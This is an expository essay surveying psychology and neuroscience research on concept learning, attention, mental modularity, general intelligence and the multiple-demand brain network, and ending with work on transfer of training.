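Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks as soon as they hatch, which means looking at a pinhead-sized bump on the genitals. Irving Biederman, a perceptual psychologist, had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference in a well-known set of 18 pictures, and had failed. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987). The bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females.

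Biederman and Shiffrar then tested people with no experience on the same 18 pictures. These novices were right 60.5% of the time at first, and 84% of the time after about a minute with a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for. People who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professional chick sexers scored 72%.

The test was harder than the professionals' usual work, so it doesn't show that a minute of instruction beats decades of practice. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult cases, and the professionals were used to live birds, which they can press gently to make the bump clearer. At work they reported being right more than 99% of the time, at nearly a thousand birds an hour. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the novices had learned the right feature. Before reading the sheet, the novices tended to miss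 different pictures from the professionals (a correlation of 0.21), but afterwards they mostly missed the same ones (0.82).

People could learn this concept in a minute, but discovering it took far longer. Farmers had kept chickens for centuries before someone in Japan found a visible difference in the late 1920s. The professionals said they had needed a couple of months to reach 95% accuracy and years to reach their best. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check their answers, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram.

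Experts can't always tell a beginner where to look. According to Horsey (2002), when training centres began teaching people to identify aircraft, the experts had no idea how they had learned to do it, so the centres had to find effective methods largely by trial and error. Instructors now tell soldiers which features to attend to.

### A useful idea that people don't think to use

Attention can also mean remembering the right thing at the right time. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue in their way, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet.

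Only 8% of people in one of their experiments found this solution without help. In another, 27 students first memorised three stories, supposedly for a memory test. One was about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined and will blow up under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The students then tried the tumour problem:

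- Of the 15 students who got no hint, three (20%) found the solution, and two of these gave only part of it and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.
- Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) found it.

Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The hint didn't say which story was relevant or how, so the students worked out the connection themselves as soon as they looked for one. When Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories, 41% of students solved the problem without a hint. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise this line of work as showing that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with a story, and a further 50% solve it after a hint.

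This is the best evidence for the phrase "once they attend", since pointing people to something they already knew made a large difference. But attention wasn't always enough. In a third experiment, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress, and were told to use their ideas on the tumour problem. Twenty-two thought of splitting the army and using different roads, but only nine of them solved the tumour problem.

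Other students in that experiment suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Many of them then proposed, by analogy, spreading the rays out over time, which doesn't work because the tumour and the healthy tissue would still get the same dose.

Comparing cases may help people notice when a solution they have seen applies to a new problem. In follow-up experiments in 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that people who had read two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it without a hint. Stating the general principle alongside a single story did little. This fits the size principle, because two stories that share almost nothing except their solution make it much clearer what the solution is. But Spencer and Weisberg (1986) didn't see the same spontaneous benefit, so the effect may be fragile.

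### When attention goes to the wrong features

Previous learning can make it harder to attend to the right features. Thalmann and Schulz note that when the features that matter for a task change, people find it hard to stop attending to the old ones. In a related effect that psychologists call "learned inattention," people who have learned that a feature is irrelevant are slower to learn about it when it later matters.

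The similarity model shows how this could happen. A learner who has mastered the Type II category ignores size, so the small and large black squares look identical. If the experimenter now puts them in different categories, the feedback will seem to contradict itself until the learner starts attending to size again. Because the learner has come to ignore size after finding it useless, they could well be slower than a beginner to learn the new categories.

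### Does attention only select, or can people create new features?

In all these experiments, people could already perceive the features they needed, such as what distinguishes a square from a triangle or a bump from a hollow. If every concept were like this, learning would only involve choosing from a fixed set of features.

Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued in *The Development of Features in Object Concepts* (1998) that people create new features when the existing ones don't separate the categories they have to learn. One supporting experiment, by Schyns and Luc Rodet, used pictures of "Martian cells" with blobs inside them. Two groups learned the same three categories and differed only in the order. The first group started with two categories that each depended on a single blob, then learned a third in which the two blobs appeared side by side. The second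 group learned the third category first. When the two blobs later appeared in the same cell but apart, the first group tended to put the cell in the third category, and the second group did not. The second group seemed to have learned the joined blobs as a single shape.

Critics objected that such a feature isn't really new, because the visual system could build it from simpler features it already had, such as edges and their positions. This is Fodor's argument applied to vision. The critics are probably right that enough edges could express any shape, but you can't attend to "the joined blob" until your mind treats it as one thing.

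Creating features also seems slower than selecting them. According to Thalmann and Schulz, repeated exposure makes people's representations of individual objects more precise and turns recurring sequences, such as the letters F-B-I, into single chunks. A minute of instruction should therefore work well when the important feature is a bump that anyone can see, and much less well when the learner has to create the feature first.

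Even if the right feature is among those a learner could consider, the learner still has to pick it. Biederman looked at the right pictures for years, so attending to the right object wasn't enough. The students in the category experiments had only three features to consider, and therefore three possible pairs. In real situations people aren't given a list of features, and with 1,000 features there would be 499,500 pairs.

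Thalmann and Schulz give the example of John Snow, who discovered that cholera outbreaks in London were connected with a particular well. Anyone could have understood the connection once Snow pointed it out, but before that there was no obvious reason to look at where people got their water rather than what they ate or how their street smelled. Psychologists have studied in great detail how people choose among a handful of features, but they know much less about how people come to suspect that a feature matters. Without a teacher, the suspicion has to come from something the learner already knows or expects.

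## What is the case for a mind made of specialised parts?

If learners can't consider every possible feature, something has to narrow their search. One proposal is that evolution did much of the narrowing in advance by giving the mind separate systems, each specialised for a particular kind of thing, such as faces, sentences or other people's intentions.

### Fodor's modules

Jerry Fodor, whose argument against concept learning came up earlier, gave this idea its vocabulary in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a specialised system a module and listed nine typical features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains roughly as follows:

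| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The module handles a narrow class of inputs, such as faces. |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether you want it to or not. English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. |
| Limited central access | You are aware of its results but not of the steps that produced them. |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less. |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use what you know in other parts of your mind. |
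| Shallow outputs | It delivers everyday categories such as DOG, not theoretical ones such as PROTON. |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuits in the brain. |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can disable it and spare the rest, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces. |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a regular schedule, as language does. |

A module needs most of these features to some degree, and encapsulation matters most. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. The lines still look unequal even after you have measured them and know they are equal. Long-term experience does seem to affect the illusion, since hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert hardly see it.

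Fodor thought that perception and language are modular, but he exempted the "central" systems that decide what to believe. Anything a person knows could be relevant to any question. As he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think how to connect them. A belief's plausibility also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. An encapsulated system could not take all this into account.

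Fodor, the best-known defender of modules, left room for general reasoning, and a good deal of concept learning seems to belong there. To connect cholera with a well, John Snow had to combine what he knew about disease with what he knew about where people got their water. A disease module without access to the second kind of knowledge would never have made the connection. But Fodor suspected that psychologists would never be able to explain how such an open-ended process works.

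### What infants start with

Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey think human learning begins with systems of core knowledge. They look for these systems partly by finding where infants fail, because abilities with different limits probably depend on different systems.

In 2002, for example, Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser let infants aged 10 and 12 months watch an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers. The infants could then crawl to either container. They preferred two crackers to one, and three to two, but showed no preference between three and four, two and four, or even three and six. When the crackers stayed in view, they did choose six over three, which showed that they wanted more. The researchers concluded that infants keep track of each hidden object separately and can follow no more than about three at once. When the crackers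 differed in size, the infants chose the larger total amount, so they weren't exactly counting.

In a 2000 experiment by Fei Xu and Spelke, six-month-olds could tell arrays of 8 dots from arrays of 16, but not 8 from 12. Their success with dots depended on the ratio between the numbers, yet older infants failed with two and four crackers, which have the same ratio as 8 and 16. It's hard to see how a single ability to compare quantities would produce both results. However, the tasks differed in other ways. Six-month-olds have also had time to learn, so the experiments are better evidence that the systems are separate than that they are inborn.

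Core knowledge is a theory only of where learning starts. Carey argues that children go on to build concepts that no core system can represent, such as the number seven.

### The mind as a collection of adaptations

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, extended the claim of specialisation to the reasoning that Fodor had exempted. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), they compare the mind to the body, in which the heart pumps blood, the liver removes poisons, and no single organ does both. They also cite vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, so one all-purpose alarm would be much less useful.

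Their first main argument is that no single criterion of success works across all the problems our ancestors faced. To learn by trial and error, you need to know what counts as an error. Sex with a close relative is an error in evolutionary terms, but helping that relative usually isn't, so someone who generalised from avoiding the first to avoiding the second would do badly. Evolution favours whatever spreads an organism's genes over many generations, and nobody can observe that effect in one lifetime.

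People can't rely on others to teach them the right behaviour either. According to Hamilton's rule, evolution favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the reproductive success the helper loses, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related (1/2 for full siblings). Suppose a woman would lose 4 units by helping her brother, and he would gain 6. She shouldn't help, because half of 6 is 3, which is less than 4. But from her brother's point of view her loss counts for half, so he benefits because 2 is less than 6. Their mother is equally related to both of them, so she benefits because 4 is less than 6. Both should therefore urge the woman to help, and if she learned from her family she would learn the wrong rule.

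This is a strong argument that people need many inborn goals and aversions. It is a much weaker argument against general concept learning, because predictions do have a common criterion of success. A prediction about a gear, a cloud or a cousin is right or wrong in the same sense, and you can often find out which within minutes. Cosmides and Tooby partly anticipate this objection when they complain that psychologists have paid too much attention to how people acquire knowledge and too little to how they regulate action. That complaint has less bearing on natural abstractions, which are mostly about knowledge.

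Cosmides and Tooby's second argument does apply to concepts. They define a fully general system as one with no built-in content, so it has to evaluate every alternative it can define. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem, and an organism that relied on such a system would starve or get eaten before it finished. This is the problem of the apple pictures again, and they are right that a learner with no expectations can't solve it.

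It doesn't follow that the expectations must come in separate, specialised packages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections by the philosopher Richard Samuels. He argues that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices. DreamCoder, which used one procedure to build a different library for each domain, is a small working example. Samuels also argues that a system can have access to everything its owner knows without searching all of it every time.

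Cosmides and Tooby allow that some mechanisms may be general, provided that specialised ones surround them. Their arguments support only this mixed view. The claim that nearly the whole mind is specialised, known as "massive modularity", needs separate evidence.

The case also depends on what its defenders mean by a module. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban drop Fodor's list and treat functional specialisation as the central idea. On that definition, a device whose function is to learn about anything could arguably be a module too, and the dispute about generality would disappear. The version worth arguing about also requires modules to be domain-specific, as most defenders of massive modularity do, according to a 2024 paper by Egeland.

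### No free lunch

People sometimes support the specialised view with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published for machine learning in 1996. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for some objects and has to predict the labels of the rest. Let err(A, f) be the share of unseen objects that learner A can expect to get wrong if f is the true way of labelling everything. Then for any two learners A and B,

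Σ err(A, f) = Σ err(B, f),

where each sum runs over every possible labelling f. In other words, if all labellings are equally likely, every learner does equally well on what it hasn't seen.

You can check this with the daxes. After four labelled examples, 16 categories still fit, and four kinds of object remain unseen. Each unseen kind is a dax in eight of the 16 categories. A learner who guesses SMALL OR RED will therefore get two of the four right on average, as will a learner who prefers the most complicated category available or someone who tosses a coin.

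The theorem rules out a learner that is best, or even better than guessing, across all possible worlds. But nearly all of those worlds are noise. If you write each labelling as a string of ones and zeros, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are so few short descriptions. Anything as orderly as a gear would be extremely rare.

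Now suppose simple categories are more likely, so that SMALL OR RED has a probability of one half and the other 15 categories share the rest equally. The learner who guesses SMALL OR RED now gets about 2.9 of the four right on average, and one who always gives the opposite answers gets about 1.1. If the same preference for simplicity also works for shapes, illnesses and machines, a single learner can use it for all of them and be general in every practical sense.

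The theorem doesn't favour specialised minds either. A mind with a thousand specialised devices is also a learner, so it does no better than chance when averaged over all possible worlds. Every successful learner needs some assumptions about the world, but these could be as specific as "snakes are dangerous" or as broad as "similar things behave alike", and we can't learn from mathematics which kind an animal has.

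### What rats blame for feeling ill

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in 1966. They gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click whenever a rat licked it, so the taste, light and click always came together. The researchers then gave some rats electric shocks and made others ill with X-rays or a toxin. Later they offered the rats flavoured water without the light and click, and plain water with them.

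The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but readily drank the "bright, noisy" water. The rats that had received shocks did the reverse. Both groups had experienced the same combination of cues, so a learner that treated all cues alike would have avoided both kinds of water after either punishment.

Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in 1982 in one-day-old rats, which had had little chance to learn from earlier meals that food causes illness. The pups linked illness with a taste, and shock with the texture of a surface. The bias also varies between species. Quail, which rely heavily on sight to find food, readily learn to avoid water of a particular colour if they fall ill after drinking it.

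People have this bias too. The psychologist Martin Seligman developed an aversion to béarnaise sauce after a stomach flu, even though he knew the sauce hadn't made him ill. His aversion was encapsulated in much the way Fodor described, while some other part of his mind had correctly identified the flu as the cause.

This is about the best evidence for specialised learning. It shows that animals can learn one connection after a single bad experience and hardly learn another at all, even when they perceive both cues equally well. Still, the rats could have linked light with shock and taste with illness by forming associations in both cases. A general associative process with different starting expectations for different pairs of events would produce the same behaviour as two separate devices.

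### Looking for cheaters

The most famous evidence in humans comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, G, 7 and 8, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other"?

The answer is A and 8, because only a card with an A and without a 7 can break the rule. Most people choose A and 7, or just A. Only about 10% get it right (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995, *Relevance theory explains the selection task*). Familiar subject matter doesn't help much. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) reports that 5–30% of people succeed with rules that describe facts. In one of its own examples, 26% of people correctly tested a rule that everyone with a certain disease is forgetful.

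But when the rule is that teenagers who borrow their parents' car must refill the tank, 76% of people correctly check the teenagers who borrowed the car and those who didn't fill the tank. Success rates are usually 65–80% on problems like this, where breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting the requirement. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have a specialised system for detecting cheaters, without which cooperation could not have evolved.

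They also tested rules that nobody could have come across before, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. Over 70% of people found the right cards when the story presented such rules as being about a privilege that had to be earned, such as eating cassava, but fewer than 25% did when it presented the same rules as descriptions.

People look for cheaters even when logic requires a different check. The offer "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50" is logically broken only if someone hands over a watch and doesn't get the money. But about 70% of people given offers in this form checked for anyone who had taken the benefit without giving what was asked in return, such as someone who took the $50 and kept the watch.

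Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people hardly reason about the cards at all. They work out what the speaker means, as in any conversation, and pick the cards relevant to that. "If A, then 7" suggests that there are cards with both an A and a 7, so people choose those two. But people naturally understand some statements as denials. If someone asks whether there is any cheap champagne and you answer, "If it's real champagne, it's expensive," you are denying that any champagne is cheap. A listener who wanted to check this would look at the champagne and at the cheap bottles, which is the correct choice. Rules about borrowing cars forbid a combination in the same way.

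This account implies that a suitable context should make the puzzle easy in any domain. In the 1995 experiments, more than half of people solved purely descriptive versions. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos* (2001), Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues made the puzzle hard with rules about what someone must do, and more than 80% of people chose wrongly. There is also an older result that cheater detection can't explain. About 60% of people solve the puzzle when the rule is "If P, then not Q", where the correct cards are the two that the rule mentions.

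Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby answered in 2000 that a well-designed mind would use the most specialised system that fits a problem, and that cheater detection is more specialised than understanding speech. They also showed that people can solve the puzzle without a rule containing "if". In one story, a farmer says he wants corn and a villager says he wants potatoes, and many participants still chose the right cards when asked which villagers might have cheated.

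Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, replied that people have to understand a story before a cheater detector could do anything with it. More damagingly, they pointed out that researchers in many of these experiments had told people to look for cheaters, which turns a puzzle about a rule into the much easier task of finding members of a category. When Sperber and Girotto gave 100 students tasks of this easier kind, 68% chose the right cards for possible cheaters, 73% for gliders, and 91% for a made-up category, food that isn't Italian.

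The researchers then repeated the story about corn and potatoes but asked some students to look for people who had made an exchange. At most 10% of these students chose the cards for detecting cheaters, compared with 33–43% of those told to look for cheaters. So people don't seem to check for cheating automatically when they recognise a trade.

In a 2015 review, Cosmides and Tooby still counted relevance theory among the explanations that experiments had eliminated. Their other evidence included similar results among the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and patients with schizophrenia who reasoned poorly on other tests but detected cheaters normally. Most of this evidence relies on the same card puzzle, though. Sperber and Girotto claim that nobody has tested the cheater-detection hypothesis properly, not that it is false, and that seems the fairest verdict. They think that understanding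 speech may also be the work of a specialised module, so their own explanation doesn't favour general reasoning.

Whichever explanation is right, people who understand the word "if" often fail to apply it to letters and numbers. Like the fortress story, its meaning is general knowledge that people use only when something about the problem brings it to mind.

### How could a general mechanism evolve?

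Cosmides and Tooby say that evolution could not prepare us for problems our ancestors never met. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, respond that our ancestors had to cope with unpredictability itself. During the last million years, parts of Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe, sometimes within decades. An animal that could work out new ways to find food would have had an advantage over one that could only use the old ways.

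They agree that a mind without goals would be paralysed by the number of things it could do, but they think motives solve this problem. A hungry child considers only actions that might lead to food. The child can cry, copy someone else, or make a plan, and feeling full shows that it worked. Hunger, fear and lust would each provide a separate test of success, and one general problem solver could serve them all. This seems a good answer to Cosmides and Tooby's first argument, but it requires accepting that the motives are specialised.

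Chiappe and MacDonald also describe experiments in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings. Some ravens got the meat by pulling up a length of string with the beak, holding it down with a foot, and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and the birds found it suddenly, without gradual trial and error.

Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that natural selection can't adapt anything to novelty, because a trait spreads only if it helps repeatedly. He argues that new problems have new details but share abstract relations, such as similarity, cause and effect, and things that tend to occur together. Selection could have built these relations into the mind because they turn up in almost every problem.

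He presents this as a refutation, but it seems more like a revision that supporters of the view he is criticising could accept. The resulting mind could still handle unfamiliar problems, and it would have the kind of broad assumptions that the no-free-lunch theorem requires. If natural abstractions exist, these relations would help a learner find them in nearly any subject.

Endress (2019), in *Duplications and domain-generality*, suggests that an ability may look general because the mind contains many copies of it. Genes often duplicate during evolution, and the copies can then take on new roles. Old World monkeys and apes, for example, gained three-colour vision when a gene for a light-sensitive protein duplicated and the copy changed. Endress suggests that the same has happened to mental mechanisms.

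Endress's main example is noticing repetition, as in "dubaba", where the last two syllables are the same. People can detect repetition in sounds and pictures, and ducklings and bees can detect it too. But even within language, people notice it for some kinds of item and not for others. This fits better with separate repetition detectors in separate places than with one general detector. Endress calls such mechanisms "domain-bound".

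If he is right, how well someone spots a pattern in one domain should only weakly predict how well they spot it in another, and using the ability in two domains at once shouldn't cause interference. A single shared mechanism would tend to produce the opposite. Copies would also limit learning, because a truly new domain might not have one. Evidence that people can do the same thing with syllables, shapes and smells is therefore not enough to show that they have general machinery. We also need evidence about whether these abilities vary together and interfere with each other, some of which comes from the brain.

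### Which theses does the specialised view deny?

Supporters of the specialised view deny that human cognition is domain-general, but they disagree about how much of it is specialised. Fodor argued that perception and language are specialised, core-knowledge theorists say the same of the starting points of learning, and Cosmides and Tooby say it of almost all cognition.

Specialised systems can solve problems they didn't evolve for, and people can combine their outputs. But Cosmides and Tooby would regard success on problems our ancestors didn't face as a by-product, and they expect it to be patchy. They describe people's performance at things like chess and college statistics as "generally poor and uneven". Their theory doesn't guarantee that people can learn every natural abstraction, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they could.

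The specialised view explains why some learning is quick, such as learning which foods to avoid. It also suggests that people should learn more slowly about things their ancestors never encountered. Yet adults need only one example to recognise a character from an unfamiliar alphabet, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a special system for it. Expectations that people acquire during their lives can evidently speed up learning too, even if older visual systems also help.

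Whether other minds would share human abstractions depends on where our inborn assumptions come from. Some of Cosmides and Tooby's examples, such as that objects are solid and that things which move by themselves are usually animals, are facts about the world that a quite different learner could discover from enough data. But an aversion to sex with siblings reflects the reproductive interests of a particular kind of animal. Another mind could learn that humans have this aversion, but would have no reason to acquire it.

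## Is there general machinery in the brain, and does training it carry over?

If people learn everything with the same machinery, people whose machinery works unusually well should be good at many things. Test scores fit this prediction. People who do well at defining words also tend to do well at remembering digits or finding the next shape in a series. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904, and John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found it in all of them, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021). To explain the pattern, Spearman proposed that every test measures a general factor, which he called *g*, plus something specific to that test.

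### How g comes out of test scores

Spearman modeled each test score as λg + e, where g is a number that belongs to the person, λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and e is everything specific to the test, including luck on the day. If scores and g both have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs, because g is the only thing they share. If every pair among four tests correlates at 0.4, all four have the same λ, so λ² = 0.4 and g accounts for 40% of the variance between people on each test. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so researchers look for the values of λ that fit them best.

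A simpler method is to take the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. This gives a higher figure, here (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 55%, because the sum also includes some of the variance specific to each test. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports the same two figures, 40% and 55%, for four tests with correlations of 0.3 to 0.4. Carroll's studies also gave about 40%, sometimes more. *The Psychologist* reported that Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found much the same pattern outside the West, where the first factor explained almost half of the variance on average.

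But several unrelated mechanisms can also produce a single factor. Suppose that focusing, switching between tasks, and updating what you hold in mind are three unrelated abilities. Test A needs focusing and switching, test B needs switching and updating, and test C needs updating and focusing. If the abilities vary equally and each score is the sum of the two that the test needs, every pair of tests shares one ability and correlates at 0.5. The calculation above then produces a g that explains half of the variance, although no ability contributes to all three tests.

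Godfrey Thomson proposed a model of this kind in 1916, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe a modern version called process overlap theory. They think many tests rely on the same executive processes, which keep people focused on a task and protect what they are holding in mind from distraction. These processes act as a bottleneck. In a simplified version, your chance of solving a problem is your chance of staying on track multiplied by your chance of having the specific skill. Someone who would solve 80% of verbal problems and 60% of spatial ones with perfect focus, but who stays on track only half the time, will solve 40% and 30%. Poor focus lowers both scores, while the scores of people who nearly always stay on track depend mainly on their specific skills. This would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high ones.

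On this view, g is like socioeconomic status, which summarizes things like income and education but doesn't cause them. In a simulation, scores generated by overlapping processes produced a strong g even though no process was common to all the tests. Evidence from real people is weaker. Troche et al. (2021) looked for the overlapping general processes the theory needs and found no evidence that they cause the correlations between test scores, though other processes might. Deary and colleagues say the cause of g is still unknown.

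Process overlap theory gives little support to the view that the mind consists of specialised devices. Kovacs and Conway think there are several executive processes, but that these work across domains. They point out that verbal and spatial memory correlate more strongly when people have to do another task while remembering, such as reading sentences. The generality seems to lie more in controlling attention than in storing information.

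Test scores are also limited in a more basic way, because g only summarises differences between people. If everyone had equally good general machinery, it would produce no differences in scores, and so no g, however heavily they all relied on it. So it helps to look at what happens in one person's brain during different tasks.

### Brain regions that respond to many kinds of difficulty

A set of brain regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active during many kinds of demanding tasks. The neuroscientist John Duncan called this set the "multiple-demand network." Researchers measure the activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

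One of the largest studies of the network is by Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, who analysed scans of 449 people during three pairs of tasks:

- In a memory task, people saw a series of pictures and had to say whether each one matched the picture two steps earlier. In the easy version they only had to look for one particular picture.
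- In a reasoning task, they worked out whether two objects differed in shape or texture, and then whether another two objects differed in the same way. In the easy version they were told which feature to compare.
- In a listening task, they did sums. The comparison was with listening to short fables and answering a question about each.

The researchers divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas. In each half, ten areas formed a core that responded strongly in all three comparisons, and another 17 around them responded less consistently. Some areas responded slightly more strongly to one of the tasks than to the others.

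Averaging many brains can make neighbouring regions look like one, so Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher examined each person's brain separately in 2013. They compared hard and easy versions of several tasks, including arithmetic and remembering words or positions, and found that the same patches of cortex responded to very different kinds of difficulty. These patches often lay next to specialised ones.

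Brain damage is better evidence than brain activity that a region is necessary for a task, because a region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Assem and colleagues cite several studies in which damage to parts of the network was associated with a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. Fluid intelligence is almost impossible to distinguish statistically from g.

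The network's activity depends on what the task is about, so it does more than register effort. Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024) note in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* that patterns of activity there differ with the content of many mental activities. In monkeys, individual neurons in what seem to be the same regions often respond to combinations of features that change with the task. That is roughly what we would expect from machinery that has to work on any subject.

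Still, these experiments mostly test how people follow instructions, not how they form concepts. They are good evidence that the brain has general machinery for holding the parts of a task in mind and putting them together, which would matter for learning from an explanation. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that the errors associated with low fluid intelligence increase as a task gets more rules, and that even rules people know don't currently apply can cause errors. So a teacher who adds three exceptions to a simple rule may make the rule itself harder to use.

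### Skills too new to have evolved

If the brain had only specialised machinery, it would have to learn recent inventions such as writing and computer code with tissue that evolved for something else. Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist, thinks this happens and calls it "neuronal recycling".

Reading is his best example. Literate people have a small region on the underside of the left half of the brain, the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 couldn't read and 22 had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more this region responded to writing and the less it responded to faces. It seems to be specialised visual tissue that has taken on a new use, which can happen even in adults. But this kind of change takes a lot of practice, so it can explain how an experienced reader recognises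 words at a glance, but not how someone could learn a new concept from one or two examples.

Code gave a different result. Although it has symbols and grammar, understanding it relies primarily on domain-general executive regions of the brain rather than the language areas. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020, *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*) scanned 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for young children. The participants predicted what a short program would do. In other trials they read the same steps described in ordinary sentences, which let the researchers separate reading code from working out the answer.

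The multiple-demand network responded more strongly to code than to the matching sentences, and for Python it did so in 17 of the 20 regions examined. The language areas responded weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. No region seemed to specialise in code. People therefore seem to use general machinery to read code, though most of the participants had only a few years' programming experience, and a specialised region might take longer to develop.

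Longer experience doesn't seem to move code into the language areas. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* describes scans of 15 programmers with 5 to 22 years' experience. Here too, reading code engaged frontal and parietal regions, which overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics. Activity within these regions also differed between instructions that repeat a step and instructions that make a step conditional, so the regions seem to represent something about what the code means, not just how hard it is.

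Advanced mathematics is harder to classify. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016), 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated humanities specialists listened to statements and had four seconds to judge each one true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, topology or geometry, and others were about history or nature, such as the claim that ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. The mathematicians were right about 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the others. The humanities specialists were right about 37% of the mathematical ones, barely better than guessing.

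In the mathematicians, all four kinds of mathematics activated much the same brain areas. These lay outside the language areas and overlapped with those that both groups used for simple arithmetic and recognising numerals. In a lecture, Dehaene (2017) proposed that high-level mathematics recycles areas involved in time, number and space.

But many of these areas also belong to the multiple-demand network, so the same result could show general machinery. Amalric and Dehaene doubt that the network is fully general, because even the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest ones about history and nature. This is a good argument that the network doesn't respond to everything difficult. However, people can judge a statement about ancient Greece largely by remembering what they know, whereas they had to work out the mathematical ones. The network may be general across subjects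 but serve only one kind of thinking, in which people have to put together steps they haven't rehearsed.

Research on blind people shows how flexible some of the brain's more specialised tissue can be. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth. The blind mathematicians used the same network as sighted ones, so the network can evidently develop without visual experience. They also used the visual cortex, perhaps either for mental imagery or because it had taken on a different function.

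In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found causal evidence that visual cortex can help process touch. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt visual cortex while people read by touch. The pulses led to more mistakes in people who had gone blind early in life, but not in sighted people. This counts against Fodor's view that modules have a fixed neural architecture, since tissue that normally serves one sense can serve another. But the change takes years of blindness beginning in childhood, so it is evidence of flexible development rather than learning on demand.

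### Does training carry over?

If people use the same machinery for many tasks, exercising it might improve all of them. Teachers once defended Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901 by having people practise simple skills, such as estimating the areas of rectangles. Their estimates improved a great deal, but much less for different shapes or sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks share elements.

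Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. For example, studying algebra to get better at geometry relies on near transfer, while studying it to get better at Chinese relies on far transfer (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*).

Hopes for far transfer rose in 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory had raised fluid intelligence. Their participants practised following a series of sounds and a series of positions at the same time, noticing when either matched what had come a set number of steps earlier. Later studies of this task had mixed results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reported no improvement in either.

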